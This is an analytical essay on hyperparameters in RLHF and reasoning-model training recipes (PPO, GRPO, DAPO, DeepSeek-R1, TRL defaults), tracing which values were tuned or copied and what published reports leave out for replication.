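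R1's Codeforces rating is a more independent check because it depends on whether programs pass test cases. It rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over the stage, whereas coding performance fell in the run that DeepSeek uses to illustrate reward hacking. But the first 1,300 steps included coding problems, and gains from those steps could have offset a loss in the last 400. A rating from step 1,300 would show whether this happened, but DeepSeek reports results only for the start and end of the stage.

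## Which values were tuned and which were copied

When several recipes share a value, their agreement is stronger evidence for it if each team tuned the value independently. If four teams each tried a range of learning rates and settled on 1e-6, that would be strong evidence for 1e-6. If three of them had copied the first, the evidence for choosing 1e-6 over other values would come from one team's experiments, and the other three would have shown only that 1e-6 doesn't ruin a run.

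A team can compare a value with alternatives, copy it from cited earlier work, take it from a software library, or give no explanation for it. The table sorts three of the main settings this way. "Swept" means the report describes a comparison of at least two values, and a dash means the setting isn't part of this comparison. A team may have run a sweep even if its report doesn't mention one.

| Recipe | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Clip range |
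|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Swept | Swept | Unexplained |
| Anthropic's assistant | Swept, no scores given | Swept, no scores given | Unexplained |
| *Llama 2* | Unexplained | Unexplained | Unexplained |
| AlpacaFarm | Swept | Swept | Not stated |
| Tülu 3 | Swept in part at 8B and 70B; copied with a citation at 405B | Swept | Unexplained |
| R1's first stage | Unexplained | Unexplained | Called crucial, no scores given |
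| *DAPO* | Unexplained | No penalty | Lower limit kept at the usual default; upper limit compared with 0.2 |
| GRPO baseline of Zheng and colleagues | – | – | Swept, no scores given |
| LoRA runs of Yin and colleagues | Copied with a citation | – | – |

Teams tuned learning rates and KL coefficients much more often than clip ranges. The searches vary in quality, from OpenAI's grid search over learning rates, judged by human ratings, to DAPO's comparison of two upper clip limits.

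None of the recipes in the table cites a library as the source of these three settings. Smaller studies do so more often, which lets readers trace a value from one project to the next.

### The learning rate 1.41e-5

The learning rate 1.41e-5 is easy to trace because two teams are unlikely to pick such an odd number independently. It goes back to OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), which used PPO to train a 774M version of GPT-2 against a reward model. The paper used this rate, with batches of 1,024 responses, to train the policy to continue a book excerpt for 24 tokens in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. For summarizing articles and forum posts, it used a rate of 7.07e-6 and a batch size of 512.

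The two learning rates are √2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵/√2, so one is twice the other, and the batch sizes also differ by a factor of two. OpenAI may have scaled the learning rate with the batch size, or picked both rates from a grid. For fine-tuning, the paper describes a search over eight learning rates for the supervised baselines but none for the policy.

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, later made 1.41e-5 its default learning rate for PPO. *PPO Trainer*, the manual page for TRL version 0.11.4, credits OpenAI's summarization work as its inspiration, although the rate matches the one for the style tasks. TRL's default batch size is 128, an eighth of OpenAI's. If OpenAI scaled the learning rate with the batch size, the corresponding rate for TRL would be about 1.8e-6.

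TRL also adopted a KL coefficient that changes during the run. Ziegler and colleagues had found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore set a target for the KL divergence and had the program adjust β after each batch:

$$e=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e)$$

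The KL coefficient changes by at most 2 percent per batch, rising when the policy is too far from the reference model and falling when it is too close. Halving it takes at least 35 batches. TRL's version starts the coefficient at 0.2 and sets the target KL divergence to 6 nats.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) lists the same values under Ziegler's name, together with a λ of 0.95 and an ε of 0.2. It used a 117M GPT-2 and sequences of 40 tokens, with a learning rate of 1.41e-5 for both PPO and Generative Distributional Control, a different fine-tuning method. Sharing the rate keeps the comparison simple, but a rate that suits PPO may not suit another algorithm.

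The learning rate from OpenAI's 2019 paper, 1.41e-5, was still in use in 2025. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with their own algorithm, KLQ, which trains the policy by predicting how much reward each token will lead to. They used 1B Pythia models and took their settings from TRL, saying that the defaults had "previously been optimised for PPO". The 2019 paper gives little evidence that this was true of the learning rate. But Brown, Wells and colleagues also tested other rates for both algorithms, on summaries and dialogue. Although their model and some of their tasks differed from those in the 2019 paper, they found 1.41e-5 a good choice in every case, with noisy scores.

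### What changed between two versions of TRL

TRL has since changed its default. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page for version 1.9.0, the implementation now follows *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the replication study that used a learning rate of 3e-6 at every stage.

| PPO setting | TRL 0.11.4 | TRL 1.9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1.41e-5 | 3e-6 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 at the start, then adjusted toward a KL divergence of 6 | 0.05 |
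| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| γ | 1 | 1 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weight of the critic's loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inner epochs | 4 | 4 |

Hugging Face checked the new implementation by training a 1B model to summarize forum posts. A language model judge preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the supervised model it started from. The new settings work on this task, but the test doesn't compare them with the old ones.

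Two papers can both report "TRL's default settings" and still have learning rates that differ almost fivefold. Brown and colleagues list a learning rate of 1.41e-5, the default in version 0.11.4, and a KL coefficient of 0.05, the default in version 1.9.0. They used a modified copy of TRL, possibly of a version in between. The defaults of either version in the table would not reproduce their run.

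Ai2's 8B Tülu 3 recipe matches the right-hand column in every row except the learning rate, which is 3e-7. So many matches suggest a common source, even though the table at the start of this section lists Tülu 3's clip range as unexplained. The KL coefficient is a partial exception, because Ai2 compared several values before choosing 0.05.

### The clip range 0.2 and the λ that came with it

The usual clip range of 0.2 goes back to tests that Schulman and colleagues ran on simulated robots in 2017. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues chose a few PPO settings themselves for language models and kept the defaults of PPO2, an existing implementation, for the rest. InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant, Llama 2 and Tülu 3 all used 0.2, as do both versions of TRL.

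Among the recipes compared here, DAPO (2025) was the first to report testing a clip range other than 0.2 on a language model, eight years after the robot experiments. The actions in those experiments were joint movements, while a language model's actions are choices among tens of thousands of tokens. The earlier recipes' agreement on 0.2 therefore adds little to the original evidence.

A value can also persist across recipes because it rarely matters. Early recipes made only four or eight small updates per rollout, so clipping had little effect. TRL's default for GRPO is a single pass over each batch, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* notes that the clipped objective then simplifies to the original, unclipped one. If a paper used this default and listed an ε of 0.2, that value would have had no effect on the result.

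The λ of 0.95 has mattered more. The table shows how much the error at the final token, which includes the score, contributes to the first token's advantage.

| Response length | Example | Weight of the final error for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 24 tokens | OpenAI's style tasks in 2019 | 31% |
| 53 tokens | Default response length in TRL 1.9.0 | 7% |
| 1,000 tokens | A short chain of reasoning | Practically zero |

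The value of λ stayed the same while responses became many times longer. Brown and colleagues varied λ for KLQ on summaries and single-turn dialogue and found 0.95 close to the best value, though higher values sometimes led to faster learning at first. DeepSeek got much better results with λ = 1 when training PPO on mathematics problems. Response length may explain why these results seem to conflict, though the difference in algorithms may also contribute. λ is worth retesting when it is copied from a summarization recipe into a reasoning recipe.

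### DAPO's settings in later work

The DAPO team trained with clip limits of 0.2 and 0.28 and a learning rate of 1e-6. The learning rate is weak evidence of who copied from whom, because it was already common. Meta had used it for Llama 2, and Ai2 had used it in its first PPO runs. DeepSeekMath was also trained with it, according to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025). A 2026 paper with the same rate could have taken it from any of these. The upper clip limit of 0.28 is much more distinctive, so it would be better evidence that a later paper copied from DAPO.

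Both verl and NVIDIA publish example DAPO configurations for their training software, so a user who starts from one adopts most of DAPO's settings without considering each one.

Published studies have been more selective. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit slightly lower, at 0.27, for their GRPO baseline. Yin and colleagues kept DAPO's algorithm but not its learning rate. Lian got the best results from DAPO after turning off dynamic sampling, the component that had produced the largest gain in the original paper.

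DAPO reported a two-point gain on AIME with 0.28 in one series of runs of a 32B model. The only other reported evidence for this value is the 0.27, which may itself derive from it. DAPO's gain is a reason to include 0.28 in a sweep, but weak evidence that the value suits a smaller model or another task.

### When a library leaves the KL penalty out

Defaults also determine whether a run has a KL penalty. TRL's GRPO trainer applies no penalty unless the user sets β to a non-zero value (Hugging Face, *TRL documentation*), while its PPO trainer applies one by default. A researcher who compares the two algorithms with default settings could therefore easily credit the algorithm for a difference that the penalty caused.

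The verl 0.4.1 documentation gives a default coefficient of 0.001 for a penalty in the reward. A later edition keeps that value but leaves the penalty off by default. Anthropic's assistant and R1 both used the same coefficient. The verl value may have come from either recipe or from neither, since 0.001 is also a natural round number to try.

Libraries can also introduce errors. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* offers TRL settings for reproducing published methods. Its DeepSeekMath example uses values from R1, including a β of 0.001, because, according to a comment in the code, the DeepSeekMath paper doesn't specify its hyperparameters. But Lian lists DeepSeekMath's settings as 64 responses per prompt, a learning rate of 1e-6 and a β of 0.04, so the comment appears to be mistaken. A user who follows the example applies one-fortieth of the original KL coefficient. Readers of a paper that used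 the example might not know about the substitution unless they also read the code comment.

### Borrowed and untuned baselines

Copied settings matter most in the baseline that a new method has to beat. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing PPO with a simpler procedure built on rejection sampling. For the PPO baseline, they wrote, "we borrow nearly all hyper-parameters from existing literature". They took the settings from an earlier PPO project by Beeching and colleagues and list four changes.

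| Setting | Beeching and colleagues | SuperHF's PPO baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 2e-5 | 5e-6 |
| Batch size | 128 | 16 |
| KL coefficient | Falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.2 throughout |
| LoRA rank | 16 | 4 |

These are among the settings that matter most, and the changes interact. With the LoRA scaling factor α unchanged, reducing the rank from 16 to 4 doubles the size of the first change to the weights, so the fourfold cut in the learning rate leaves that change at half its original size instead of a quarter. The smaller batch also gives eight times as many updates for the same number of responses, so the policy may have moved further per response than in the original project, despite the lower learning rate.

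In Mukobi and colleagues' hyperparameter sweeps, 37 percent of the PPO runs diverged and only 15 percent increased reward, while 85 percent of the SuperHF runs increased it. This suggests that SuperHF is easier to use, which was part of their argument. But the percentages depend heavily on the range of settings, because almost any method will diverge at a high enough learning rate. They are also weak evidence of how the two methods compare at their best.

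The PPO baseline improved when it started from an instruction-tuned model but not when it started from the plain LLaMA model, while SuperHF improved from both. If PPO's settings suited one starting point better than the other, tuning them separately for each might have narrowed the gap between PPO and SuperHF.

Ai2 disclosed a similar limitation in Tülu 3, where it compared PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO) and described the PPO setup as "non-tuned". PPO reached a similar average score with much less tuning than DPO, for which Ai2 had run many experiments on learning rate, data and number of epochs. Because Ai2 disclosed this, readers know to treat the PPO score as a rough lower bound on what PPO could achieve with that data and reward model.

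### An equal budget for every algorithm

One way to avoid weak baselines is to tune every method equally. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) did this for many algorithms at Google Research. The paper gives the number of algorithms as sixteen in one place and seventeen in another, and reports win rates for eighteen.

Every algorithm started from the same kind of model, a 2B Gemma model trained for the task. The team tested three combinations of task and reward: summarizing forum posts with a learned reward model, summarizing them with a rule that combined word overlap and length, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a learned reward model. For each algorithm, it chose three hyperparameters and generally tried three values of each, which gives 27 settings:

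- learning rates of 1e-7, 1e-6 and 1e-5
- KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3
- three values of a setting specific to the algorithm, such as the group size for GRPO or the sampling temperature for PPO

The team consulted the methods' developers about what to vary. The project took more than 3,500 runs and 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's AI processors. A grid of 27 settings for each of eighteen algorithms in each of three combinations accounts for at most 1,458 runs, so the total must include other runs. The list of best settings contains a learning rate of 5e-7, which isn't in the stated grid.

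The table shows the best settings for five algorithms with learned rewards and how often a 7B judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method without clipping. Its variant with a baseline subtracts the expected reward first.

| Algorithm | Best learning rate: summaries, dialogue | Best KL coefficient: summaries, dialogue | Win rate: summaries, dialogue |
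|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1e-6, 1e-7 | 0.1, 0.1 | 58%, 59% |
| REINFORCE | 1e-7, 1e-7 | 0.1, 0.05 | 64%, 67% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 1e-7, 1e-7 | 0.05, 0.05 | 69%, 69% |
| DPO | 1e-7, 1e-7 | 0.3, 0.3 | 69%, 69% |
| GRPO | 1e-7, 1e-7 | 0.3, 0.1 | 75%, 68% |

PPO came last of these five on both tasks. With 200 prompts per comparison, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so GRPO's 17-point lead on summaries is unlikely to be chance. Most differences among the other four are too small to rank them. The judge matched the correct preference only about 70 percent of the time, which adds uncertainty.

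An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee an equally good search. Spangher and colleagues used PPO's third set of trials on sampling temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and didn't vary ε or λ. If λ was poorly chosen, none of the 27 settings could correct it. The choice of λ probably matters less for short summaries than it did in DeepSeek's mathematics experiment, but PPO might still have scored higher with a different search of the same size.

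Nine of the ten best learning rates in the table are 1e-7, the lowest value in the grid, so even lower rates might have been better. The KL coefficients are also often at an end of their range. OpenAI's learning rate search for the 175B InstructGPT policy had the same weakness.

These results also seem to contradict Brown and colleagues' finding that 1.41e-5 is a good learning rate for PPO on forum-post summaries. That rate is 14 times the best one Spangher and colleagues found for PPO on the same task. The two studies used different models, batch sizes and criteria for comparing runs. Brown's team compared rates by reward minus the KL penalty. Spangher's team first selected runs by reward together with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. A policy that has moved far from its starting point may earn a high reward and still share fewer words with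 human summaries, so this criterion could favor lower learning rates, and anyone who copies a tuned rate also adopts the criterion used to choose it.

The paper lists only the best setting for each algorithm, not how much worse the other 26 were, so readers can't tell how much performance a team would lose by copying one setting for every algorithm.

### Testing copied values on a small reasoning model

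Lian tested a copied value directly by training a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on the Countdown Game, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and varying one setting at a time. For GRPO, KL coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01 gave the highest accuracy. Lower values didn't help, and the 0.04 used in DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, was significantly worse.

The penalty is weak in any single update, so its effect probably built up over the run. Low coefficients also had a drawback, because responses became shorter as β fell and sometimes contained an answer with no reasoning. Such answers can still earn the reward on this task, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem.

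Groups of four responses worked better than groups of two, and groups of eight were only slightly better than groups of four. DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per prompt, eight times the largest group tested, and the experiment doesn't show whether that many would have helped. For PPO, the common learning rate of 1e-6 gave stable training, while a higher rate reached higher accuracy with larger fluctuations.

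Dynamic sampling didn't improve accuracy in this experiment and lengthened each step by over 25 percent. Lian suggests that the filter can remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to learn from. But *DAPO* discards all the responses to a prompt together, and only when their advantages would have been zero anyway. Either the implementation differed from the published method, or something else, such as the smaller model or the easier task, caused the result.

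The final scores were close. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the starting model scored 48.4, PPO 50.3, GRPO 50.8 and DAPO without dynamic sampling 53.3. The test set has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, not including variation between training runs. DAPO's lead over GRPO could be due to chance. With margins this small, a poorly chosen KL coefficient could change which algorithm appears to be best.

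### When sharing defaults is reasonable

The strongest argument for defaults is the amount of compute that tuning takes. One of Brown's runs took about five hours on four GPUs, or 20 GPU-hours, so a grid of 27 settings would take about 540 GPU-hours for each algorithm and task. The team reports that it lacked the resources for large sweeps or many repeated runs. At the scale of R1-Zero, a full grid is infeasible even for a large company.

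Shared settings also make papers easier to compare. If two teams use the same learning rate, batch size and KL coefficient, a difference between their results is more likely to come from the change they are studying. Defaults also limit a researcher's freedom to keep adjusting a new method until it wins. Suppose two algorithms are equally good and their scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 27 settings will then score about 4 points higher, on average, than a single default setting. A paper that tunes its own method and runs the baseline once could therefore report a 4-point improvement that comes entirely from the search.

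Giving both methods the same settings removes this advantage but can introduce another, because the same number can have different effects in different algorithms, as the KL coefficient does in PPO and GRPO. Which method benefits then depends on where the settings came from. Brown and colleagues ran KLQ with settings made for PPO, and it still matched PPO's reward. If those settings favored either algorithm, it was probably PPO, which makes the result for KLQ more convincing. A higher reward for PPO under the same settings would have been poor evidence that PPO is better than KLQ.

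Testing one or two influential settings for both methods in a comparison takes less compute than a full grid. Brown's team varied the learning rate and KL coefficient for both PPO and KLQ, which showed that their comparison didn't depend on a single copied value. Settings worth testing this way include λ for PPO on long reasoning tasks and the KL coefficient for GRPO.

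## What the reports leave unstated

None of the recipes compared here includes everything needed to repeat the run. In the older PPO reports, the gaps are mostly individual numbers, such as InstructGPT's final learning rates and its λ.

| Recipe | Final policy learning rate | λ | Batch sizes | Values tried in sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Range only | Absent | Stated | Stated |
| Anthropic's assistant | Only as a fraction of the pretraining rate | Not in the main list | Not in the main list | Sweeps mentioned, values absent |
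| Llama 2 | Stated | Not in the main list | Stated | Absent |
| Tülu 3 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated in part |

The next table covers two of the 2025 reasoning recipes and adds items that a replicator would need beyond the usual settings. R1 has two columns because DeepSeek disclosed much more after its first report. "Code" marks items that the DAPO paper doesn't give but that a reader can look for in the team's released training code. The table omits λ because neither recipe has a critic.

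| Item | R1, January 2025 | R1, later versions | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | Absent | Stated | Stated |
| KL coefficient | Absent | Stated | Stated (no penalty) |
| Clip range | Absent | Stated for R1's first stage only | Stated |
| Group and batch sizes | Absent | Stated | Stated |
| Reward for a correct answer | Described without a value | Stated | Stated |
| Loss averaging | Formula only | Formula only | Formula and code |
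| Rollout temperature | Absent | Stated | Code |
| Treatment of cut-off responses | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| Values tried in sweeps | Absent | Absent | Two upper clip limits |
| Failed runs | Two failed methods | Also failed model sizes, without settings | Weaker early runs |
| Repeat runs with other seeds | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Numerical precision | Absent | Absent | Code |
| Training software | Absent | Outlined; vLLM named for generation, without a version | verl named, without a version; code |
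| Training code | Not released | Not released | Released |
| Training prompts | Not released | Sample released | Released |

Public code supplies several details that the DAPO paper omits, but it contains only the settings of one run. It doesn't include the settings that the team tried and rejected, or how much the result would vary with another seed.

### How DeepSeek disclosed R1's settings

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, explains the algorithm, the kinds of reward and the order of the training stages. It prints the GRPO formula and introduces ε and β as hyperparameters, but gives no value for either, and its only appendix is a list of contributors. DeepSeek did release the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, so anyone with enough hardware could run and test them.

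DeepSeek described two methods that had not worked well and explained why. One rewarded individual reasoning steps, and the other searched over partial answers, as game-playing programs search over moves. Replicators could therefore avoid these methods, but they still had to guess the settings of the method that worked.

Within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the missing parts. Its announcement, *Open-R1*, points out that DeepSeek had released no training code, so nobody outside the company knew which hyperparameters worked best or how they should change with model size and family. It also lists as open questions how DeepSeek assembled its reasoning data and how compute trades off against data.

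The code page for Hugging Face's *Open R1* project lists three steps: reproducing the smaller models trained on R1's outputs, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and the full sequence of stages. Hugging Face completed the first step in May 2025 with a 7B model that scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3 for DeepSeek's equivalent. A year later, the page still listed only that step as complete.

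The first step of Hugging Face's replication project, generating training text, was the easiest to do without DeepSeek's help because the released weights can produce as much text as needed. The second step, reinforcement learning, depends on settings and suitable problems that DeepSeek had not published. The missing details may have held the project back, but Hugging Face may also have had less reason to finish once other teams had published open recipes.

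*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the DeepSeek-R1 report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, on September 17, 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to reviewers, including the kinds of data it had trained on. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, was one of the reviewers.

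The *Nature* supplement has sections on hyperparameters, training data and cost that the January paper lacked. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* on DeepSeek's preprint page contains the same kinds of material. Most of the R1 values in this comparison, including the learning rate, KL coefficient and batch sizes, come from that version.

The clip range is probably the most important addition. In January, readers knew that R1 had one but had no reason to suspect a value of 10, which is 50 times the usual 0.2. Anyone replicating R1 with the usual value would have trained with a much tighter limit. The later version's list of contributions credits Zhibin Gou with proposing "a large PPO clipping strategy" to improve GRPO, and two colleagues with helping to show its significance, so DeepSeek knew that this setting mattered.

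### What the cost figures add

DeepSeek also reported that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Over 10,400 updates, that is about 69 seconds per update, or 18 minutes for each rollout and the 16 updates that follow it. Anyone replicating the run on similar hardware can use these figures to check whether their system runs at a reasonable speed.

| Part of the work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
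|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These costs help explain why there are no repeat runs. Training R1-Zero with three more seeds would have added about $600,000, twice the total in the table. Without those runs, readers don't know how much R1-Zero's scores would change if DeepSeek trained it again.

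The table covers only the successful runs. It also omits DeepSeek's first experiments, which used a model of about 30B parameters on older processors. Finding R1's settings may have cost much more than using them.

### Failed runs without their settings

In the later version, DeepSeek adds that it first tried a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses tended to become repetitive as they got longer. Models of 32B, 230B and 671B did improve, and DeepSeek recommends using sufficiently large models when testing reinforcement learning on a base model.

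DeepSeek's own results complicate that advice, because they show that a 7B model can improve substantially, at least after enough mathematical pretraining. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates. It then scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

DeepSeek gives no learning rate, clip range or length limit for the 7B and 16B runs that failed. The runs may have failed because the models were too small, because the models had too little mathematical knowledge, or because DeepSeek had not yet found good settings. A replicator would change something different in each case, and the missing settings make it harder to tell which explanation is right.

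DeepSeek says in the same passage that AIME was its main validation set during development. If DeepSeek used it to choose settings, the AIME 2024 scores are somewhat inflated, because some choices will have suited those 30 problems by luck. The effect on R1 seems modest, since it solved 75 percent of the 2025 problems when DeepSeek later tested it on them, compared with 79.8 percent of the 2024 problems.

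### What is still missing

DeepSeek has not published its training code, sweep results or numerical precision, and doesn't explain how it scored responses that reached the length limit. It gives a clip range only for R1's first stage. It is also unclear whether its code clips the probability ratio per response or per token.

Most of the prompts are also unavailable. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* mentions a data sample on DeepSeek's code page. In the later preprint, DeepSeek writes that it has released the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, but the address is a placeholder, "xxx". The next sentence mentions uploading the data as an attachment for the review, so DeepSeek probably posted the manuscript it had prepared for reviewers without filling in the link.

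Some of the disclosed numbers are inconsistent. DeepSeek lists 88,000 reasoning prompts, made up of 26,000 mathematics problems, 25,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. R1-Zero's training sampled 332,800 questions, which would be 3.8 passes through that dataset, but DeepSeek reports 1.6. The list may describe R1's data rather than R1-Zero's, or a later selection from a larger set. Anyone trying to match how often R1-Zero was trained on each problem would have to choose between the two figures.

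Even the score to aim for has changed. The table compares R1-Zero's results in the January 2025 paper with those in the later version.

| Test | January 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 77.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,444 |

Three of R1-Zero's five scores are identical in the two papers. All five should have changed if DeepSeek had replaced the model with a later checkpoint, perhaps one from after it doubled the length limit at step 8,200. DeepSeek may instead have retested the same model on two of the benchmarks, or switched to a new model and updated only some of the results. The two AIME scores are almost seven points apart, so a replication that reached 72 would match the score in the first paper but fall well short of the one in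 the second.

### DAPO's attempt to match DeepSeek

The DAPO team's replication, published in March 2025, six months before the *Nature* paper, is the best evidence on whether the missing details mattered. DeepSeek had trained the 32B Qwen2.5 base model with R1-Zero's method and reported 47 points on AIME 2024. The DAPO team started from the same model and reached 30 with plain GRPO. It then added five changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

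| Run | AIME 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Leave cut-off responses out of the loss | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clip limit | 38 | +2 |
| Penalize very long responses gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 | +1 |
| Dynamic sampling (the full DAPO recipe) | 50 | +8 |
| DeepSeek's run, as reported | 47 | |

The smaller gains in *DAPO* are uncertain. Each model answered 30 problems 32 times, for a total of 960 answers, so sampling alone could produce a standard error of up to 1.6 points in each score and 2.3 points in the difference between two scores. Gains of one or two points are within that range. The gains from the first and last changes are large enough to stand out, but *DAPO* reports no repeat training runs, and scores could vary more between training runs than between tests.

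The team concluded that the R1 paper might have omitted critical training details. It said that other groups had also struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results and cited seven papers. Two of these date from 2024, before R1 came out, so they can't have been attempts to reproduce it. They may describe related difficulties in training reasoning models, but they aren't evidence that the R1 paper left anything out.

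DeepSeek later published most of the settings for its 32B run, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| Setting | DeepSeek's 32B run | DAPO's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 2e-6 | 1e-6 |
| KL penalty | β of 0.001, reference replaced every 400 updates | None |
| Clip range | Not stated | 0.2 below, 0.28 above |
| Rollout | 512 prompts, 16 responses each, 16 updates | Same |
| Response limit | 32,768 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
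| Problems | Mathematics, programming and science | About 17,000 in mathematics |
| Length of run | More than 10,000 updates | About half as many updates |
| Sampling in the AIME test | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7 |

The batch structure is the same in both runs, so it doesn't explain the gap if the plain GRPO run used it too. Several other settings that DeepSeek left out do differ. The DAPO team trained at half DeepSeek's learning rate, with a length limit more than a third lower. A lower limit cuts off more responses, and the team's first improvement came from no longer penalizing cut-off responses. With DeepSeek's limit, that problem might have been much smaller.

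The clip range also supports the DAPO team's suspicion. Before DeepSeek disclosed its value, the team found that the usual upper limit was too tight and raised it. DeepSeek had independently raised R1's limit by much more. So at least one omitted setting probably lowered the first DAPO result. However, the higher limit added only two points for DAPO, and DeepSeek still hasn't stated the clip range for the 32B run.

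### Why the gap isn't proof

Two of the five changes fit less well with the idea that DAPO's improvements recovered what DeepSeek had left out.

The GRPO formula in the January 2025 paper doesn't divide by response length. The DAPO team started from the older version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, which does, and then removed that division. This change to loss averaging accounted for only about one point of the gap, and that part came from the team's choice of formula rather than from a hidden detail.

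Dynamic sampling is a bigger problem for the argument because it produced the largest gain. DeepSeek's published settings for the 32B run don't include it. If DeepSeek didn't use it, the run reached 47 without the technique that took DAPO from 42 to 50, so something else must have made up the difference. The DAPO team may therefore have reached its high score by a different method from DeepSeek's.

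DAPO's first result may have been lower than DeepSeek's because of the problems used in training, since DeepSeek's mix went beyond mathematics. The choice of problems is another omitted detail, though a list of hyperparameters would not have included it. DeepSeek's run was also longer, and DAPO does not report how many updates each of its intermediate runs had. A bug in the DAPO team's own code could have lowered the first result as well.

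Chance could also explain the 17-point gap between the two single runs. The DAPO paper warns that small differences in data or settings can grow during reinforcement learning and lead to very different outcomes. The gap is large, but without repeat runs nobody can say how unusual it is.

Part of the gap might also come from testing. The DAPO team took DeepSeek's 47 from the paper and couldn't check it, because DeepSeek's list of released weights doesn't include the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning. Hugging Face retested the six smaller models whose weights are public, and its AIME 2024 scores show how much results can differ for the same model.

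| Model | Hugging Face's test | DeepSeek's report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 30.7 | 28.9 | +1.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 50.8 | 55.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 65.9 | 69.7 | −3.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 69.7 | 72.6 | −2.9 |
| Llama 8B | 43.9 | 50.4 | −6.5 |
| Llama 70B | 63.0 | 70.0 | −7.0 |

Hugging Face suspected that its scores differed from DeepSeek's because DeepSeek hadn't stated how many answers per problem it averaged. DeepSeek later said it averaged 64 for AIME, as Hugging Face had. Both also used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and the same length limit. Something else must therefore have caused the differences, perhaps the wording of the prompt, the software or the program that checks answers.

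Differences of this size are too small to explain a 17-point gap, but four of the six are larger than DAPO's three-point lead over DeepSeek. The two teams also sampled differently in their tests. DAPO's 50 and DeepSeek's 47 are best treated as roughly equal.

A better test has been possible since DeepSeek published its settings. A team could train the same base model with plain GRPO at DeepSeek's learning rate, KL coefficient and length limit, then switch these back to DAPO's values one at a time. If the score rose from 30 to nearly 47 on DAPO's own problems, the omitted settings would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 30, the data, the clip range or the code would be more likely causes. Running each version with several seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

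### Closed laboratories

R1 was one of several reasoning models whose developers withheld technical details. *DAPO* says that key details are concealed in both the R1 report and OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. It makes the same complaint about xAI's Grok 3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5. Some of these models have public weights, so releasing a model's weights doesn't mean its developer has published the full recipe.

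OpenAI disclosed much less about training o1 in 2024 than it had about training InstructGPT in 2022. For InstructGPT, it published the learning rates it scanned, those at which training diverged, the batch sizes it compared and the KL coefficients it rejected. For o1, DAPO could cite only a blog post, which gives too few settings to include in this comparison's tables.

For some closed models, even the architecture and number of parameters are missing. DeepSeek left both blank for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1 when it compared them with R1. Learning rates and KL coefficients would be hard to interpret without that information, so publishing a few settings for these models would help replicators less than it did for R1.

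DeepSeek released code that runs R1 but not the code that trained it, and gives no reason. Fear of misuse would be an odd explanation, because DeepSeek released the weights even though its ethics statement acknowledges that others could fine-tune a public model to remove its safety protections. Anyone trying to do that would need the weights far more than the original training code.

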